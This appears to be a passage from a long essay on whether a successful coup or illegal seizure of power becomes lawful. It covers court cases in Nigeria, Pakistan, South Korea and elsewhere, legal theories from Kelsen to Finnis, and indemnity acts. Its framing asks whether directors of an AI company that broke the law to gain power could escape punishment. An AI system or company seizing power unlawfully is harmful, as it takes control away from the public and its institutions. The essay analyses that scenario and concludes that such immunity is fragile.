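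The question arose again in *Lakanmi*, the 1970 case in which the Court struck down the regime's decrees. The government's lawyers argued that a revolution had given the government an unlimited right to rule by decree and to stop judges from reviewing the orders of its tribunals of inquiry. The judges replied that the ministers had invited the army to govern in an emergency, so the constitution survived except where necessity required otherwise. They found no necessity for these decrees.

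The facts were awkward for the Court, because under the constitution only a Prime Minister or a properly appointed stand-in could call a valid cabinet meeting. The Court also chose an awkward case in which to challenge the government, since the decree it struck down was meant to recover the proceeds of corruption and many Nigerians supported it.

Fifteen days after the judgment, the government overrode it with a decree that made any ruling against a decree void from the date the court gave it. In 1972 the Supreme Court accepted this decree and said it confirmed an existing limit on judges. Mahmud reads this as an admission that *Lakanmi* had been wrong. In 1986, after another coup, the Court of Appeal refused to follow *Lakanmi*, saying it was concerned with "the law as it is, not as it ought to be". The Supreme Court's acceptance of the decree did not stop officers from removing General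 Gowon, whose government had issued it, in a 1975 coup.

### Pakistan: the usurper falls first

The regime that Pakistan's Supreme Court had approved in *Dosso* lasted until March 1969, when mass protests forced President Ayub Khan to resign. He handed power to the army under General Yahya Khan, who abolished the 1962 constitution the same evening. Yahya held an election in December 1970, but the military would not accept the result. Civil war followed, the eastern half of the country became Bangladesh, and in December 1971 the army turned the government over to the party that had won in the west.

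Pakistan's Supreme Court held in *Asma Jilani v Government of Punjab* (1972) that Yahya had usurped power illegally. It also overruled *Dosso*, withdrawing a legal approval that had stood for 14 years. Justice Yaqub Ali wrote that people and courts might have to stay silent while a usurper holds the means of coercion, but that the usurper should be tried for high treason at the first opportunity after losing them. The judge thought nothing else would deter other would-be usurpers.

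The Court could not cancel everything Yahya had done, because the new government owed its own position to an election held under his rules. It therefore listed acts that it would excuse:

- past and closed transactions;
- measures that the old constitution would have allowed;
- acts that promoted the good of the people;
- acts needed for the ordinary running of the state.

It excluded acts meant to entrench the usurper, and insisted that it was condoning these measures without making the regime legitimate. This is the clearest form of accepting a result, because the election stood even though the man who called it was still a usurper.

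Even so, no government tried Yahya for treason, and the Court's stand did not last. In a case after the coup of 1977, the judges used the category of acts for the good of the people to give another general almost unlimited power to legislate. That general had removed the Chief Justice, Yaqub Ali, early in the case.

### South Korea: can a successful coup be punished?

South Korea provides the fullest test of the directors' premise. Two men who had seized power there held the presidency for more than twelve years between them, and then stood trial for the seizure itself.

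The head of the Korean intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee on 26 October 1979. General Chun Doo-hwan ran the army security unit that investigated the killing. On 12 December, without the interim president's approval, Chun arrested the army chief in charge of martial law, while his friend General Roh Tae-woo sent troops in support. Soldiers fought one another in central Seoul. The interim president stayed in office, and *Martial Lawlessness* (West, 1997) calls what followed a "creeping coup". In April 1980 Chun also took over the intelligence agency. On 17 May he extended martial law to the whole country, dissolved the National Assembly and arrested opposition politicians.

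The next day troops moved against demonstrators in the southern city of Kwangju, and they took nine days to crush the resistance. *Korean Constitutionalism and the 'Special Act' to Prosecute Former Presidents* (Waters, 1996) gives an estimate of 300 or more civilian deaths. The interim president resigned in August, and Chun replaced him. Chun ruled until 1988, when Roh succeeded him after winning a direct election. Roh stepped down in 1993 in favour of Kim Young-sam, a former dissident who had merged his party with Roh's three years earlier.

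Kim at first said that history should judge his predecessors. Prosecutors followed his lead. In October 1994 they concluded that the events of 12 December had been a military insurrection, but decided not to bring charges. They also spent fourteen months investigating the events of May 1980, questioning 269 people and reviewing more than 100,000 pages. On 18 July 1995 they announced that they had "no authority to prosecute" the leaders of a successful coup, even though they recognised that the leaders had committed crimes while taking power. Koreans came to know this position as "a successful coup cannot be punished".

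The prosecutors were applying the reasoning of *Dosso* to criminal law. They held that the killers' success had put them beyond the reach of the courts, but did not claim that the killings had been lawful or that anyone had pardoned the killers. They took this position two years after the second of the two men had left the presidency. The prosecutors had also served under both men, as Daum News' *Sentenced to death and prison but ultimately walking free* (2023) points out.

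About 300 citizens asked the Constitutional Court to overturn the decision. Before it ruled, an opposition politician revealed that Roh had built up a secret fund while in office. Roh confessed to collecting 500 billion won, about $650 million at the time, and Chun faced accusations of taking more. On 24 November 1995 President Kim reversed himself and ordered his party to pass a law that would allow prosecution of the coup and the massacre. According to a leak that reached the press two days later, the Constitutional Court had decided that "a successful coup is also subject to the law".

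The Court never issued that ruling, because the citizens withdrew their petition. They were worried about another part of the ruling, on the time limit for prosecution. Korean law allowed fifteen years to prosecute crimes that carried the death penalty. The Court had already held that for most crimes this period was paused while a president was in office, since nobody could charge him. But the constitution allowed prosecutors to charge a sitting president with treason, so the period for treason was not paused. If it began on the day the interim president resigned, as the judges thought, it ended on 16 August 1995, four weeks after the prosecutors announced that they had no authority to act.

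### Restarting the clock

The National Assembly passed the Special Act on 19 December 1995 by 225 votes to 20. It declared that the time limit for prosecuting the crimes of 1979 and 1980 had been suspended until 24 February 1993, the end of Roh's presidency, because the state had faced obstacles to prosecution. Prosecutors charged both men with insurrection as soon as the act took effect and added treason charges in January.

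Several of Chun's fellow officers then challenged the Act as a retroactive criminal law, and the Constitutional Court ruled on 16 February 1996. Three of its nine judges thought the limitation period had stopped running automatically while the offenders controlled the state, and that the Act only confirmed this. Two thought the Assembly had revived prosecutions that were already out of time. The other four left the question to the ordinary courts.

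The Court still had to decide whether the Act would be constitutional if it did revive expired cases. Five judges thought it would not be, because once the time limit had passed, the accused were entitled to rely on it whatever they had done. The other four thought it would be, because the plotters' interest in the time limit was insignificant compared with the deaths, the lost freedoms and the delay to democracy. The Act survived because striking down a statute took six votes.

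Waters agrees with the five. He argues that the Assembly would not have needed the Act if the time limit had already been suspended, and that a court should not let competing interests override a defence when the accused may face death. The first argument is weak, since legislatures often pass laws to settle a doubtful point. The second is harder to answer, because the four judges' reasoning would let a legislature revive any expired case in which the crime was grave and the public angry enough. But time limits ordinarily exist to stop the state from delaying a case it could bring, and here the accused had been running the state.

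On 26 August 1996 the Seoul District Court sentenced Chun to death and Roh to twenty-two and a half years in prison for insurrection, treason and corruption. It also convicted Chun of murder for the killings in Kwangju. The judgment set a precedent that a court could punish even a successful coup, according to the press account *Why Did the Judge Sentence Jeon Du-hwan to Death?*, which uses another spelling of Chun's name. An appeal court reduced the sentences to life for Chun and seventeen and a half years for Roh.

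The Korean Supreme Court (1997) upheld the convictions on 17 April. It held that leaving an organ of government unable to function properly for some time was enough to count as overthrowing it, even if the plotters had not abolished it for good. This matters for a creeping coup, whose leaders may keep a president and a cabinet in place as cover, as Chun did for eight months.

By then all three main candidates in that year's presidential election had promised pardons. One poll found 73.8% of respondents against an unconditional pardon and another found 63.3% against any amnesty. President Kim pardoned both men on 22 December 1997 "for the sake of national unity". The president-elect, Kim Dae-jung, whom Chun's regime had once sentenced to death, had suggested the pardon. The two men had spent about two years in custody. The pardon did not cancel the money they owed. Roh repaid about 262 billion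 won, while Chun paid roughly half of his 200 billion and was still refusing to pay the rest when he died in 2021.

The courts rejected Chun's arguments that the coup's success protected him and that the time limit for prosecution had passed, but a pardon later freed him. The convictions still show that the coup had not become lawful after sixteen years, even with a peaceful handover and an elected successor. They are much weaker evidence about whether a usurper should expect to be punished. Kim changed his mind after a corruption scandal, when his party was unpopular and an election was five months away. Without the scandal, the prosecutors' view might well have stood.

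### Greece, Argentina and Turkey

Other countries have also tried former military rulers, after very different delays.

| Country | Seizure of power | Rulers left office | Trial began | Years from seizure to trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | April 1967 | July 1974 | July 1975 | 8 |
| Argentina | March 1976 | December 1983 | April 1985 | 9 |
| South Korea | December 1979 | February 1993 | March 1996 | 16 |
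| Turkey | September 1980 | November 1989 | April 2012 | 31 |

The regimes in Greece and Argentina collapsed after military disasters in Cyprus and the Falkland Islands, and they left office with little to bargain with. Trials followed within about a year and a half. The Greek court sentenced three leaders to death for the coup itself, and the government commuted the sentences to life imprisonment. The chief leader, Georgios Papadopoulos, was still a prisoner when he died in 1999.

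Argentina's prosecutors charged the commanders with murder, torture and kidnapping, but not for the coup. This avoided the argument that a coup becomes lawful if it succeeds, because a regime's control of the country is no defence to a charge of torture. It also suited Argentina because the country's Supreme Court had recognised governments created by coups since 1930.

Argentina also shows that an amnesty may not last. The last military government granted itself one in September 1983, and the new Congress annulled it within weeks of taking office. Under pressure from the army, Congress passed laws in 1986 and 1987 that ended most prosecutions, and a later president pardoned the convicted commanders. Congress annulled those laws in 2003, and the Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional in 2005. Jorge Videla, who had led the 1976 coup and received a pardon in 1990, died in prison in 2013.

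Turkey's generals protected themselves better by writing immunity into the 1982 constitution, which voters approved in a referendum that also made General Kenan Evren president. The clause lasted until another referendum removed it in 2010. A court sentenced Evren to life imprisonment in 2014, when he was 96, and he died the next year while his appeal was pending. Fiji's judges left similar clauses in force in 2025, but the Turkish example suggests that such clauses protect people only until a majority decides to remove them.

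These countries are in the table because they held trials, so nobody can read a usurper's odds from it. Many others held none.

### Forbidding judges to validate a coup

Some countries have tried to rule out acceptance in advance. Article 6 of Pakistan's 1973 constitution made it high treason to abrogate or subvert the constitution by force. The generals who took power in 1977 knew this, and announced that they had only put parts of the constitution "in abeyance". The Supreme Court accepted the distinction. General Pervez Musharraf used the same formula after his coup in October 1999, and the Court upheld that takeover too in 2000.

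Pakistan's parliament closed the gap in 2010 with the Eighteenth Amendment, which extended treason to suspending the constitution or holding it in abeyance, and barred every court, including the Supreme Court, from validating such an act. The amendment also declared that, despite any court judgment, Musharraf had proclaimed his 1999 emergency without lawful authority, though it kept most of the laws made under the emergency in force. Parliament thus overrode a court's validation of the emergency, much as Nigeria's generals had overridden a court ruling against them.

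No court tried Musharraf for the original coup, but he was tried for a later act. In November 2007, while president, he suspended the constitution again and dismissed dozens of senior judges. He resigned in 2008. In December 2019, when he was living in Dubai, a special court convicted him of high treason for the 2007 emergency and sentenced him to death. The next month the Lahore High Court ruled that the government had set up the special court unlawfully. The Supreme Court restored the conviction in January 2024, eleven months after Musharraf's death.

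Pakistan's Twenty-seventh Amendment, passed in November 2025, created a Federal Constitutional Court and added it to the courts that may not validate high treason. But it also gave lifelong immunity from criminal proceedings to the president and to officers who hold the rank of field marshal, including the army chief, Asim Munir. If that immunity covers treason, the person best able to carry out a coup can no longer be tried for one, even though no court may validate it.

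In 1994, Argentina amended its constitution to make acts of force against the constitutional order void, with no possibility of later validation, and to bar pardons for the people who commit them. The amendment is meant to prevent both acceptance of the result and forgiveness of the offender.

A ban of this kind is weakest during a coup, when the country most needs it. Judges who obey it may lose their posts, and their replacements will have sworn an oath to the new order. No general in full control has yet tested Pakistan's 2010 clause. The ban is more useful after a regime falls, because the accused can no longer use an old judgment in his favour as a defence. It may also frighten the colonels and civil servants whose cooperation a plotter needs, since they have longer careers ahead of them than he does.

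### What could a usurper have predicted?

In December 1979, a lawyer could have told Chun with some confidence that no Korean court would act against him while he ran the country, but could only have guessed what would happen afterward. By then Pakistan had condemned a fallen usurper without trying him, and Greece had imprisoned its usurpers for life. Chun sensibly left power to a friend, which protected him for five more years. He could not have known that the friend's successor would be a dissident, that a scandal would break in 1995, or that opponents of the Special Act would fall one vote short of defeating it.

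The legal devices meant to protect a usurper are easy to reverse. A legislature can retroactively declare a coup lawful and later retroactively declare it unlawful, as Pakistan's did. One assembly may restart a time limit that another set. Immunity lasts longer when the usurper still has something to bargain with, such as an army that might return, so he often depends on the same force for protection after leaving office as he did while in power.

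Prosecution may also make other dictators less willing to give up power. West notes this prediction about Chun's trial, but thinks dictators might instead behave with more restraint because they could no longer take impunity for granted. Both responses make sense, depending on whether the ruler has already committed his crimes. The risk of prosecution gives an officer still planning a coup a new reason not to attempt it, but it also gives a ruler who has ordered a massacre a new reason to stay in power.

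For the directors, premise 5 therefore holds only while they keep control or their successors choose to leave them alone. In Korea, Turkey and Pakistan, usurpers were prosecuted after they had given up office, in Turkey more than twenty years after. To protect its directors, a company that broke the law to win would have to keep its power for as long as they lived or find a safe way to give it up.

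## Does legal theory say that success makes law?

Pakistan's Supreme Court relied on the Austrian legal philosopher Hans Kelsen when it upheld the coup of 1958, and judges in several other countries followed the court's example. If Kelsen showed that whoever wins makes the law, those judges were only applying a respected theory. Whether he showed this depends on steps in his argument that the judges mostly examined too briefly.

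Kelsen thought the legal philosophy of his day mixed law with politics and morals, or reduced it to a social science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* explains that he wanted a "pure" theory that avoided both. So he left aside whether laws are just and asked what lawyers must assume when they call something a law.

### A chain that ends in an assumption

In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, an extract from the 1967 translation of his *Pure Theory of Law*, Kelsen traces a chain of authority to explain why a prison officer's hanging of a man is an execution and not a murder. A judge ordered the hanging under a criminal statute, which a legislature passed using powers that the constitution gave it. An earlier constitution may have authorised the present one, but a lawyer who keeps going back will reach a first constitution that no earlier law authorised anyone to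 make. Kelsen remarks in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945) that whoever made that constitution may have been a usurper.

Kelsen held that no fact can show, by itself, what anyone ought to do, so the lawyer cannot complete the chain by pointing out that people obey this first constitution. A bandit may succeed in getting people to hand over their money, but his demand does not bind them, because no rule gives him authority to make it. Lawyers therefore have to presuppose a rule at the top of the chain, roughly that people ought to behave as the first constitution prescribes. Kelsen called this rule the basic norm, or *Grundnorm*. No parliament enacts it, and lawyers take it for granted, mostly without noticing, whenever they treat a constitution as binding.

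So far the argument would work equally well for the constitution of ancient Rome. Kelsen rules that out with a condition about facts, which gives the argument its final steps:

1. A rule is valid only if a higher valid rule authorised somebody to make it.
2. This chain ends in a first constitution that no higher enacted rule authorised.
3. To treat any rule in the chain as valid, lawyers must presuppose a basic norm that tells people to follow that constitution.
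4. They presuppose a basic norm only for a legal order that is by and large effective, meaning that people mostly obey its rules and officials mostly apply them.
5. When one order loses its effectiveness and another gains it, lawyers therefore drop the old basic norm and presuppose a new one.

A single rule can survive a good deal of disobedience, but if the whole order stops working, every rule in it loses its validity.

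For Kelsen, effectiveness is still only a condition of validity. He compares a legal order to a man, who must eat to live, although living is not just eating. Lawyers call a statute valid because of how a legislature made it, and ultimately because of the basic norm, but they stop calling it valid when the legal order collapses. "Success makes law" is therefore a poor summary of his view, since he denied that any fact, including success, could make a rule binding.

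### Founders and traitors

The judges in *Dosso* took their contrast between successful revolutionaries and traitors from Kelsen's example of a group that tries to replace a monarchy with a republic by force. If people generally come to behave as the republican constitution requires, lawyers will judge conduct by the republic's laws and treat the group's proclamation as the founding of a new legal order. If the attempt fails, they will treat the proclamation as evidence of treason, even if everything the group did before it failed was the same as in the successful case.

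Kelsen counts as a revolution any change of constitution by a route that the old one did not provide, so a quiet coup by ministers is as much a revolution as an uprising. After a revolution, new rulers usually leave most ordinary law alone, and people say that it "remains" in force. Kelsen argues that only its content remains, because the new order has adopted the old rules, as German law once adopted Roman law, and their validity now comes from the new constitution. Peftinas (2025), in *Unconstitutional Legality*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, finds this idea in Pakistan in 1958, when the President issued an order keeping existing laws in force. On Kelsen's account, Pakistan would have had no law of contract without some such adoption, explicit or tacit.

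This creates a problem when the old constitution has stopped working but the new rulers do not yet control the country. Lawyers then have no effective order for which to presuppose a basic norm, and Peftinas points out that the country would have no law and, strictly, no courts. Rhodesia's Chief Justice thought he was in roughly this position in 1968, when he limited the regime to its predecessor's powers.

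Kelsen also didn't say how much obedience is enough. He set only outer limits, saying that rules nobody could break would be pointless and rules everyone ignores are not law. He said a gang of robbers has no legal order because its commands lack "lasting effectiveness", but he would call those commands law if the gang controlled a territory and shut out every rival order. The word "lasting" is a problem for the Pakistani judges, who declared the revolution a success after about 20 days. Peftinas thinks effectiveness is Kelsen's only test, but finds nothing in Kelsen to suggest that a takeover succeeds as soon as its leader announces it.

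### Does this bind a judge?

Kirkby's *Inventing Necessity* describes how judges across the Commonwealth turned Kelsen's analysis of revolutions into a practical legal test. The judges reasoned that the new order was effective, that lawyers presuppose a basic norm for an effective order, and that judges therefore had to uphold it. This conclusion does not follow, because the premise about lawyers only describes how they think once they treat an order as law. It does not give a judge a duty to treat the order that way, and under Kelsen's own ban on deriving duties from facts, the judge cannot derive that duty from the regime's success.

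*Grundnorm and Constitution* (Hopton, 1978) makes this point against the Rhodesian judges, who asked whether the regime had succeeded in "setting up" a new basic norm. A government can set up a constitution, but the basic norm is an assumption that people make when they describe the law. By treating the two as the same, the judges could present a political decision as a discovery. Hopton quotes Kelsen's reply to another critic, where Kelsen denied ever holding "the foolish opinion" that his propositions bind a judge as legal norms do. On this reading, legal theorists begin work only after the courts have decided which constitution to apply.

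Kelsen's basic norm, that one ought to comply with an established and effective constitution, states what people already assume if they regard the constitution as binding. A defender of the judges might read its wording as an instruction, but a judge who does not yet regard the constitution as binding has not made this assumption, and nothing in the theory requires her to. Kelsen even allowed that an anarchist would not call the legal order valid, according to the notes to J. W. Harris's *When and Why Does the Grundnorm Change?* (1971).

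Kelsen's view of international law offers another possible source of a rule that binds courts. He thought international law contained a principle of effectiveness, under which an authority that actually controls a country is its lawful government. If so, lawyers do not have to presuppose each country's basic norm, because international law supplies it. But a rule about which government other states should deal with does not settle whose orders a national judge should enforce. In the Rhodesian case, the Privy Council refused to apply within a country the distinction that international law draws between lawful and merely actual governments.

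Any test of effectiveness is also circular when judges apply it to their own rulers. A. M. Honoré, one of the critics whom Hopton discusses, pointed out that a regime is effective partly because courts enforce its laws. The judges were therefore asking whether the regime was effective in order to decide whether to enforce its laws, which would help make it effective. R. W. M. Dias said more harshly that effectiveness is "only what the judges choose to regard as such", and that the Rhodesian judges, whose evidence included the state of the building trade, had built it up "layer by layer" before treating it as an objective fact.

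Harris was more sympathetic to the judges. In a passage that Hopton quotes, he argued that presupposing a new basic norm means deciding to read a set of laws as a consistent whole, which "entails no value commitment". Harris also separated several senses of "valid" that Kelsen conflated. A rule may be valid because a higher rule authorised it, or because the legal order it belongs to is effective, but neither makes it morally binding. A judge could therefore accept that a new constitution was law in her country without approving of it. He has a point, since judges routinely have to work out what the law is, whether or not they like it. Hopton replied that a judge's decision, unlike a theorist's, has practical effects and may keep a man in prison.

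Peftinas offers what seems to me a better defence than Harris's, though it should be put cautiously.

 

He accepts that Kelsen did not write for courts, and that the judges overlooked the difference between a theory and a legal rule. But a judge who believes Kelsen has correctly described her own country's law should, to be consistent, either accept what his theory implies about revolutions or explain why she doesn't.

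This works well when the revolution is long past. A judge who insisted that a constitution overthrown 30 years ago was still the law would be wrong about her country. In the first months after a coup, however, it is not yet settled which constitution is the law, and she and her colleagues are helping to settle it. If she refuses to apply the new constitution, she may lose her post, but she has not made a mistake about the nature of law.

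According to Harris, Dias suggested that if the Rhodesian judges had refused on moral grounds to accept the regime's constitution, they might have forced the new order to include the principle they were defending. Fiji's judges did something similar in 2025, in safer conditions, when they recognised a constitution but not all of its amendment rules. Dias also wanted to build morality into the basic norm, so that judges could not presuppose one for an order that perpetuated inequality. Hopton replied that the constitution, not the basic norm, may be repugnant, and that a lawyer can describe a constitution accurately and still condemn it. Hopton is right about that, but his reply does not count against Dias's practical advice to judges.

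### Hart and the practice of officials

The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought lawyers could do without a presupposed norm. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that every legal system has a rule of recognition, which officials use to identify the other rules. Under a simple one, whatever Parliament enacts is law. Nobody has to assume that this rule is valid, because it exists as a practice among officials, who follow it and criticise colleagues who do not. In a passage quoted by Harris, Hart gives two conditions for a legal system to exist. People must generally obey the rules that count as valid under it, and officials must accept its rule of recognition as a common public standard for their own conduct.

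An observer following Hart would judge whether a coup has changed the law by watching which constitution the judges, police and land registrars use. Ordinary people need only obey, even if out of fear. Hart's test is more practical than looking for an assumption in lawyers' minds. It also helps to explain why usurpers care so much about winning over the courts, and why Rhodesia was so hard to classify while its officials were divided.

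The test is much less useful to a judge deciding which constitution to accept, because Hart refers her to the one that officials like her accept. He was aware of the problem. He wrote that when courts settle a new question about the most fundamental rules, they may get their authority to decide it only after they have decided, and "all that succeeds is success". A follower of Hart could fairly reply that an account of what law is need not tell anyone what to do in a crisis. But then a usurper cannot use Hart's account to show that a judge must give way.

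### What survives the constitution?

John Finnis, a legal philosopher at Oxford, disputed Kelsen's claim that a revolution ends the whole legal order. In his 1973 essay *Revolutions and Continuity of Law*, he argued that a validly made law stays valid until it expires or somebody repeals it under the rules in force at the time. On this view, Pakistan's contract law remained valid in 1958 without anyone having to revalidate it. Finnis (2011), in *Philosophy of Law*, later explained that "legal system" can mean either a set of rules or the society that has those rules, with its people and institutions lasting through time. A coup may break the set of rules while the society continues.

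He also gave reasons why people treat old laws as binding. Someone who has kept the rules for years, to other people's benefit, can fairly expect them to do the same, and sensible people will not build a factory if every contract might lapse overnight. A coup does not remove either reason. This account fits ordinary experience better than Kelsen's, since married couples do not think after a coup that their marriage depends on the new rulers' tacit consent.

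Kelsen could reply that Finnis explains why people want the old rules to continue, but not what authorises them. The principle of continuity also helps least after a coup, because it says that a law lasts until someone repeals it under the rules in force, and the two sides disagree about which rules those are. Finnis thought the fundamental question in Rhodesia was whether the colony was still part of one country with Britain or had already become a separate country. He considered it incoherent to use a theory that claims to be free of values, such as Kelsen's, to guide judges on what they ought to do about a revolution.

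J. M. Eekelaar looked for guidance that judges could openly use. Writing about Rhodesia in 1967, he suggested that the basic norm might have split, so that parts of the old constitution kept their legal force alongside a change that had happened in fact. According to Hopton, he reminded the judges, without success, that effectiveness was only a condition of validity. In *Principles of Revolutionary Legality* (1973), Eekelaar argued that law contains principles as well as enacted rules, and that these principles can guide a court when the constitution no longer can. One favours recognising rulers whose control is unshakeable, because the public has an interest in settled government. Others favour government by consent, or forbid a court to let itself be used for injustice.

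This theory comes closer than any other here to what the judges in Grenada and Fiji said they were doing, and it makes the judge's choice explicit. Eekelaar's best reason for thinking the principles should outlive the constitution is that common-law judges developed many of them over centuries, independently of it. He has more trouble explaining how judges should weigh them. Two honest judges could start from the same list and disagree about a regime that is secure but unpopular, and the list would not show which of them was wrong.

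### Was the coup lawful all along?

Kelsen comes nearest to saying that success makes law. Lawyers presuppose the new basic norm only after people have begun to obey, which is why Peftinas describes the norm as looking backwards. Lawyers then treat the winners' proclamation as an act that created law, although most of them would have called it a crime when it was made.

But they treat only the making of the constitution as creating law. Other acts in a coup, such as shooting a sentry or locking up a minister, create no rules, and whether they remain punishable depends on the new order. On Kelsen's account, the old criminal code lost its validity with the rest of the old law, so no one can be convicted under it unless the new rulers adopt it. They normally do, and they can exempt themselves. Any immunity therefore comes from their own law, and a later legislature may remove it. Kelsen held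 that a legal norm can have any content, which would include an order to put the founders on trial. His theory is consistent with what happened in South Korea, where the courts convicted two former presidents of seizing power but did not undo the ordinary laws made during their rule.

*Revolutionary Creation of Norms of International Law*, an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, calls the creation of a norm "revolutionary" when the norm establishes itself as law in spite of its illegality. On this account, the norm becomes law, but that does not retroactively legalize the way it was created.

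The other theories offer a usurper even less support. Officials who share one of Hart's rules of recognition might agree to treat a regime's earliest decrees as valid, as judges in Seychelles did, but they could equally agree not to. If Finnis is right about continuity, the old law of treason, like the law of contract, survives the coup until someone with authority repeals it. A judge using Eekelaar's principles could uphold an early tax law to protect people who had relied on it, and still find no grounds in those principles to excuse the officers who seized the treasury.

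### Does the winner have a right to obedience?

All this concerns legal validity, not the moral right to rule, though Kelsen's vocabulary can suggest otherwise. His "principle of legitimacy" is only that a legal rule lasts until someone ends it in the way the law provides, and when he calls an effective government "the legitimate government of the state", he means the lawful one. Mahmud complains that judges who followed Kelsen used "validity" and "legitimacy" interchangeably. A court that found a government legally valid could then seem to give it general moral approval, which Kelsen had never offered.

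Immanuel Kant argued on moral grounds in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that subjects never have a right to overthrow their ruler. Doing so would destroy the only authority able to settle disputes about rights, and make them judges in their own case. He thought the attempt deserved death. But he also held that once a revolution has succeeded and set up a new constitution, subjects must obey the new authority in good faith, even though the revolution was wrong.

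The two claims are consistent because Kant bases the duty to obey on the need for public law, not on any merit in the winner. People have a duty to live under public law instead of each enforcing a private view of their rights, and after the revolution only the new government can provide it. The revolution remains a wrong, and Kant thought a deposed monarch who tried to regain his throne would be within his rights because the revolt had been unjust. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he had already said that people should not be forced back under an old constitution once a revolution had brought them a better one, even though the rebels could justly have been punished during the revolution.

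Jean-Jacques Rousseau denied that success creates a duty to obey. He argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that if strength gave a right to obedience, anyone who overpowered the strong would inherit that right, and the duty would end as soon as a person could safely disobey. Someone who hands a purse to an armed robber is being prudent, and would do nothing wrong by hiding it. This is a good argument against the view that winning itself confers a right. It is weaker against Kant, who based the duty on the need for public law, which a robber does not supply.

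Kant's argument is harder to apply to regimes that provide legal order unevenly. A government may run honest courts for most people while persecuting a minority, whose members can reasonably ask what they get in return for obeying. Finnis's theory allows for this complaint. He argues that no fact alone can give anyone a reason to obey, so the reason must be some human good that obedience serves. In his view, citizens should presume that they are morally obliged to obey their community's law, but serious injustice in the law's content, or in how it was made, can defeat that presumption. People may therefore owe it to one another to keep paying taxes and honouring contracts under a usurper, though his victory alone gives them no duty to him.

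## When do governments forgive illegal acts that turned out well?

In the examples so far, the people who broke the law also took over the government, or tried to. The AI company in the opening example might win without taking over the government. The legislature, courts and police would still be working, and the company's directors would hope that officials who could punish them chose not to. Governments sometimes make that choice, when a legislature passes a statute, a head of state grants a pardon, or a prosecutor declines to bring charges.

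A legislature can forgive the most. If it retroactively validates an act, it removes both the crime and any private claim for damages. A statute of indemnity usually does less. It may block prosecutions, lawsuits or both while leaving the act unlawful, or let the victim win in court and have the treasury pay the damages. A later legislature can repeal such a statute, as Argentina's did with its amnesties. The US Constitution, however, forbids retroactive criminal laws, so Congress probably could not restore criminal liability it had already removed.

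An American president can pardon only federal crimes, so a state may still prosecute, and the injured person may still sue. A president can grant a pardon before anyone brings charges, as Gerald Ford did for Richard Nixon in 1974, but not before the act. Once the offender has accepted the pardon, a later president can't take it back.

When a prosecutor decides not to bring a case, the act is still an offence, and the next prosecutor may charge it until the time limit runs out.

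### Indemnity Acts in Britain and its colonies

The constitutional lawyer A. V. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885), saw Indemnity Acts as striking evidence of Parliament's sovereignty, since only a body with no legal superior could make illegal acts legal after the fact. Many of these Acts were routine. Parliament passed one in almost every year from 1727 to 1828 to protect people who had taken public office without first taking communion in the Church of England, as the law required. This allowed Protestant dissenters to hold office even though the law against them had not been repealed.

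The Indemnity Act of 1801 dealt with more serious acts. It blocked suits and prosecutions over the arrest and detention of people accused of treason during the war with revolutionary France. Parliament had repeatedly suspended habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner can make a court examine his detention. The suspension delayed a prisoner's release or trial, but it didn't make an unlawful arrest lawful, so without the Act he could have sued the officials responsible once he was free.

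Dicey recognised that a government which could suspend habeas corpus and then expect an indemnity had nearly arbitrary power. He thought this power was limited because officials could not be sure that Parliament would protect them, especially if the public suspected serious abuses. They also could not know how widely Parliament would word the Act. In his view, an official who had treated a political prisoner with reckless cruelty could still have been punished after 1801.

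An Irish case from the same period supports Dicey on the wording but is less reassuring about abuse. During the rebellion of 1798, the sheriff of Tipperary, Thomas Judkin-Fitzgerald, had a teacher named Bernard Wright flogged over a harmless note in French, which the sheriff could not read. Wright sued. The sheriff relied on an indemnity act, but the jury awarded Wright £500. The Irish Parliament then passed a broader one.

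Colonial officials learned to want broadly worded indemnity acts. In *Responsible government in the Dominions*, Arthur Berriedale Keith advised anyone who acted under martial law to obtain an indemnity act, because otherwise a judge might assess his conduct "in cold blood long after the events". He reported that colonies "invariably adopted" such acts after martial law.

After a rising in Jamaica in 1865, forces under Governor Edward Eyre killed more than 400 people. The island's legislature passed an indemnity act that protected Eyre, and he gave the assent that made it law. When a man named Phillips sued him in England for assault and false imprisonment, the court held in 1870 that the act blocked the claim. In 1907 the Privy Council refused to hear an appeal from Natal for a similar reason. According to a passage quoted in *Responsible government in the Dominions*, the judges said they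 could not consider "the policy or expediency or wisdom" of Natal's indemnity act, only whether it applied.

### Captain Little's bill

The early American system treated victims better. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. That December, Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish* after it left a French port in what is now Haiti. The ship turned out to be Danish, and its owners sought damages from Little personally.

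In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held that Little owed the owners $8,504 in damages for a seizure he had made under the President's orders. Neily and Cavedon (2023), in *Brief of the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, quote Chief Justice John Marshall's admission that he had at first thought the orders might excuse Little from paying damages, though they could not make the seizure lawful. Marshall accepted that Little had acted in good faith, but concluded that "the instructions cannot change the nature of the transaction".

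Little then asked Congress for the money. In the winter of 1806–07 Congress passed *An Act for the relief of George Little*, which required Treasury officials to settle his damages, interest and charges. The public paid, but the seizure remained unlawful and the owners kept their award, whereas Phillips got nothing from Eyre.

Little's case was not unusual. Pfander and Hunt (2010), in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, studied the petitions that federal officers sent to Congress before the Civil War and found "relatively routine indemnification". Neily and Cavedon cite their figure that Congress granted about 60% of these requests. The rest failed, and officers with hopeless cases may never have petitioned. Even a successful officer could wait years for relief. Little had been exposed to the claim for more than seven years when Congress acted.

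Governments can take decades to forgive an illegal act, even when it accompanied a success. Andrew Jackson defeated a British army at New Orleans in January 1815, then kept the city under martial law for two more months. He jailed a state legislator who criticised him in a newspaper, and then the federal judge who ordered the man's release. Once the danger had passed, the judge fined Jackson $1,000 for contempt of court, which he paid. Congress refunded the fine with interest in 1844, 29 years after the battle and seven years after Jackson finished his second term as president.

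### Lincoln acts first and asks later

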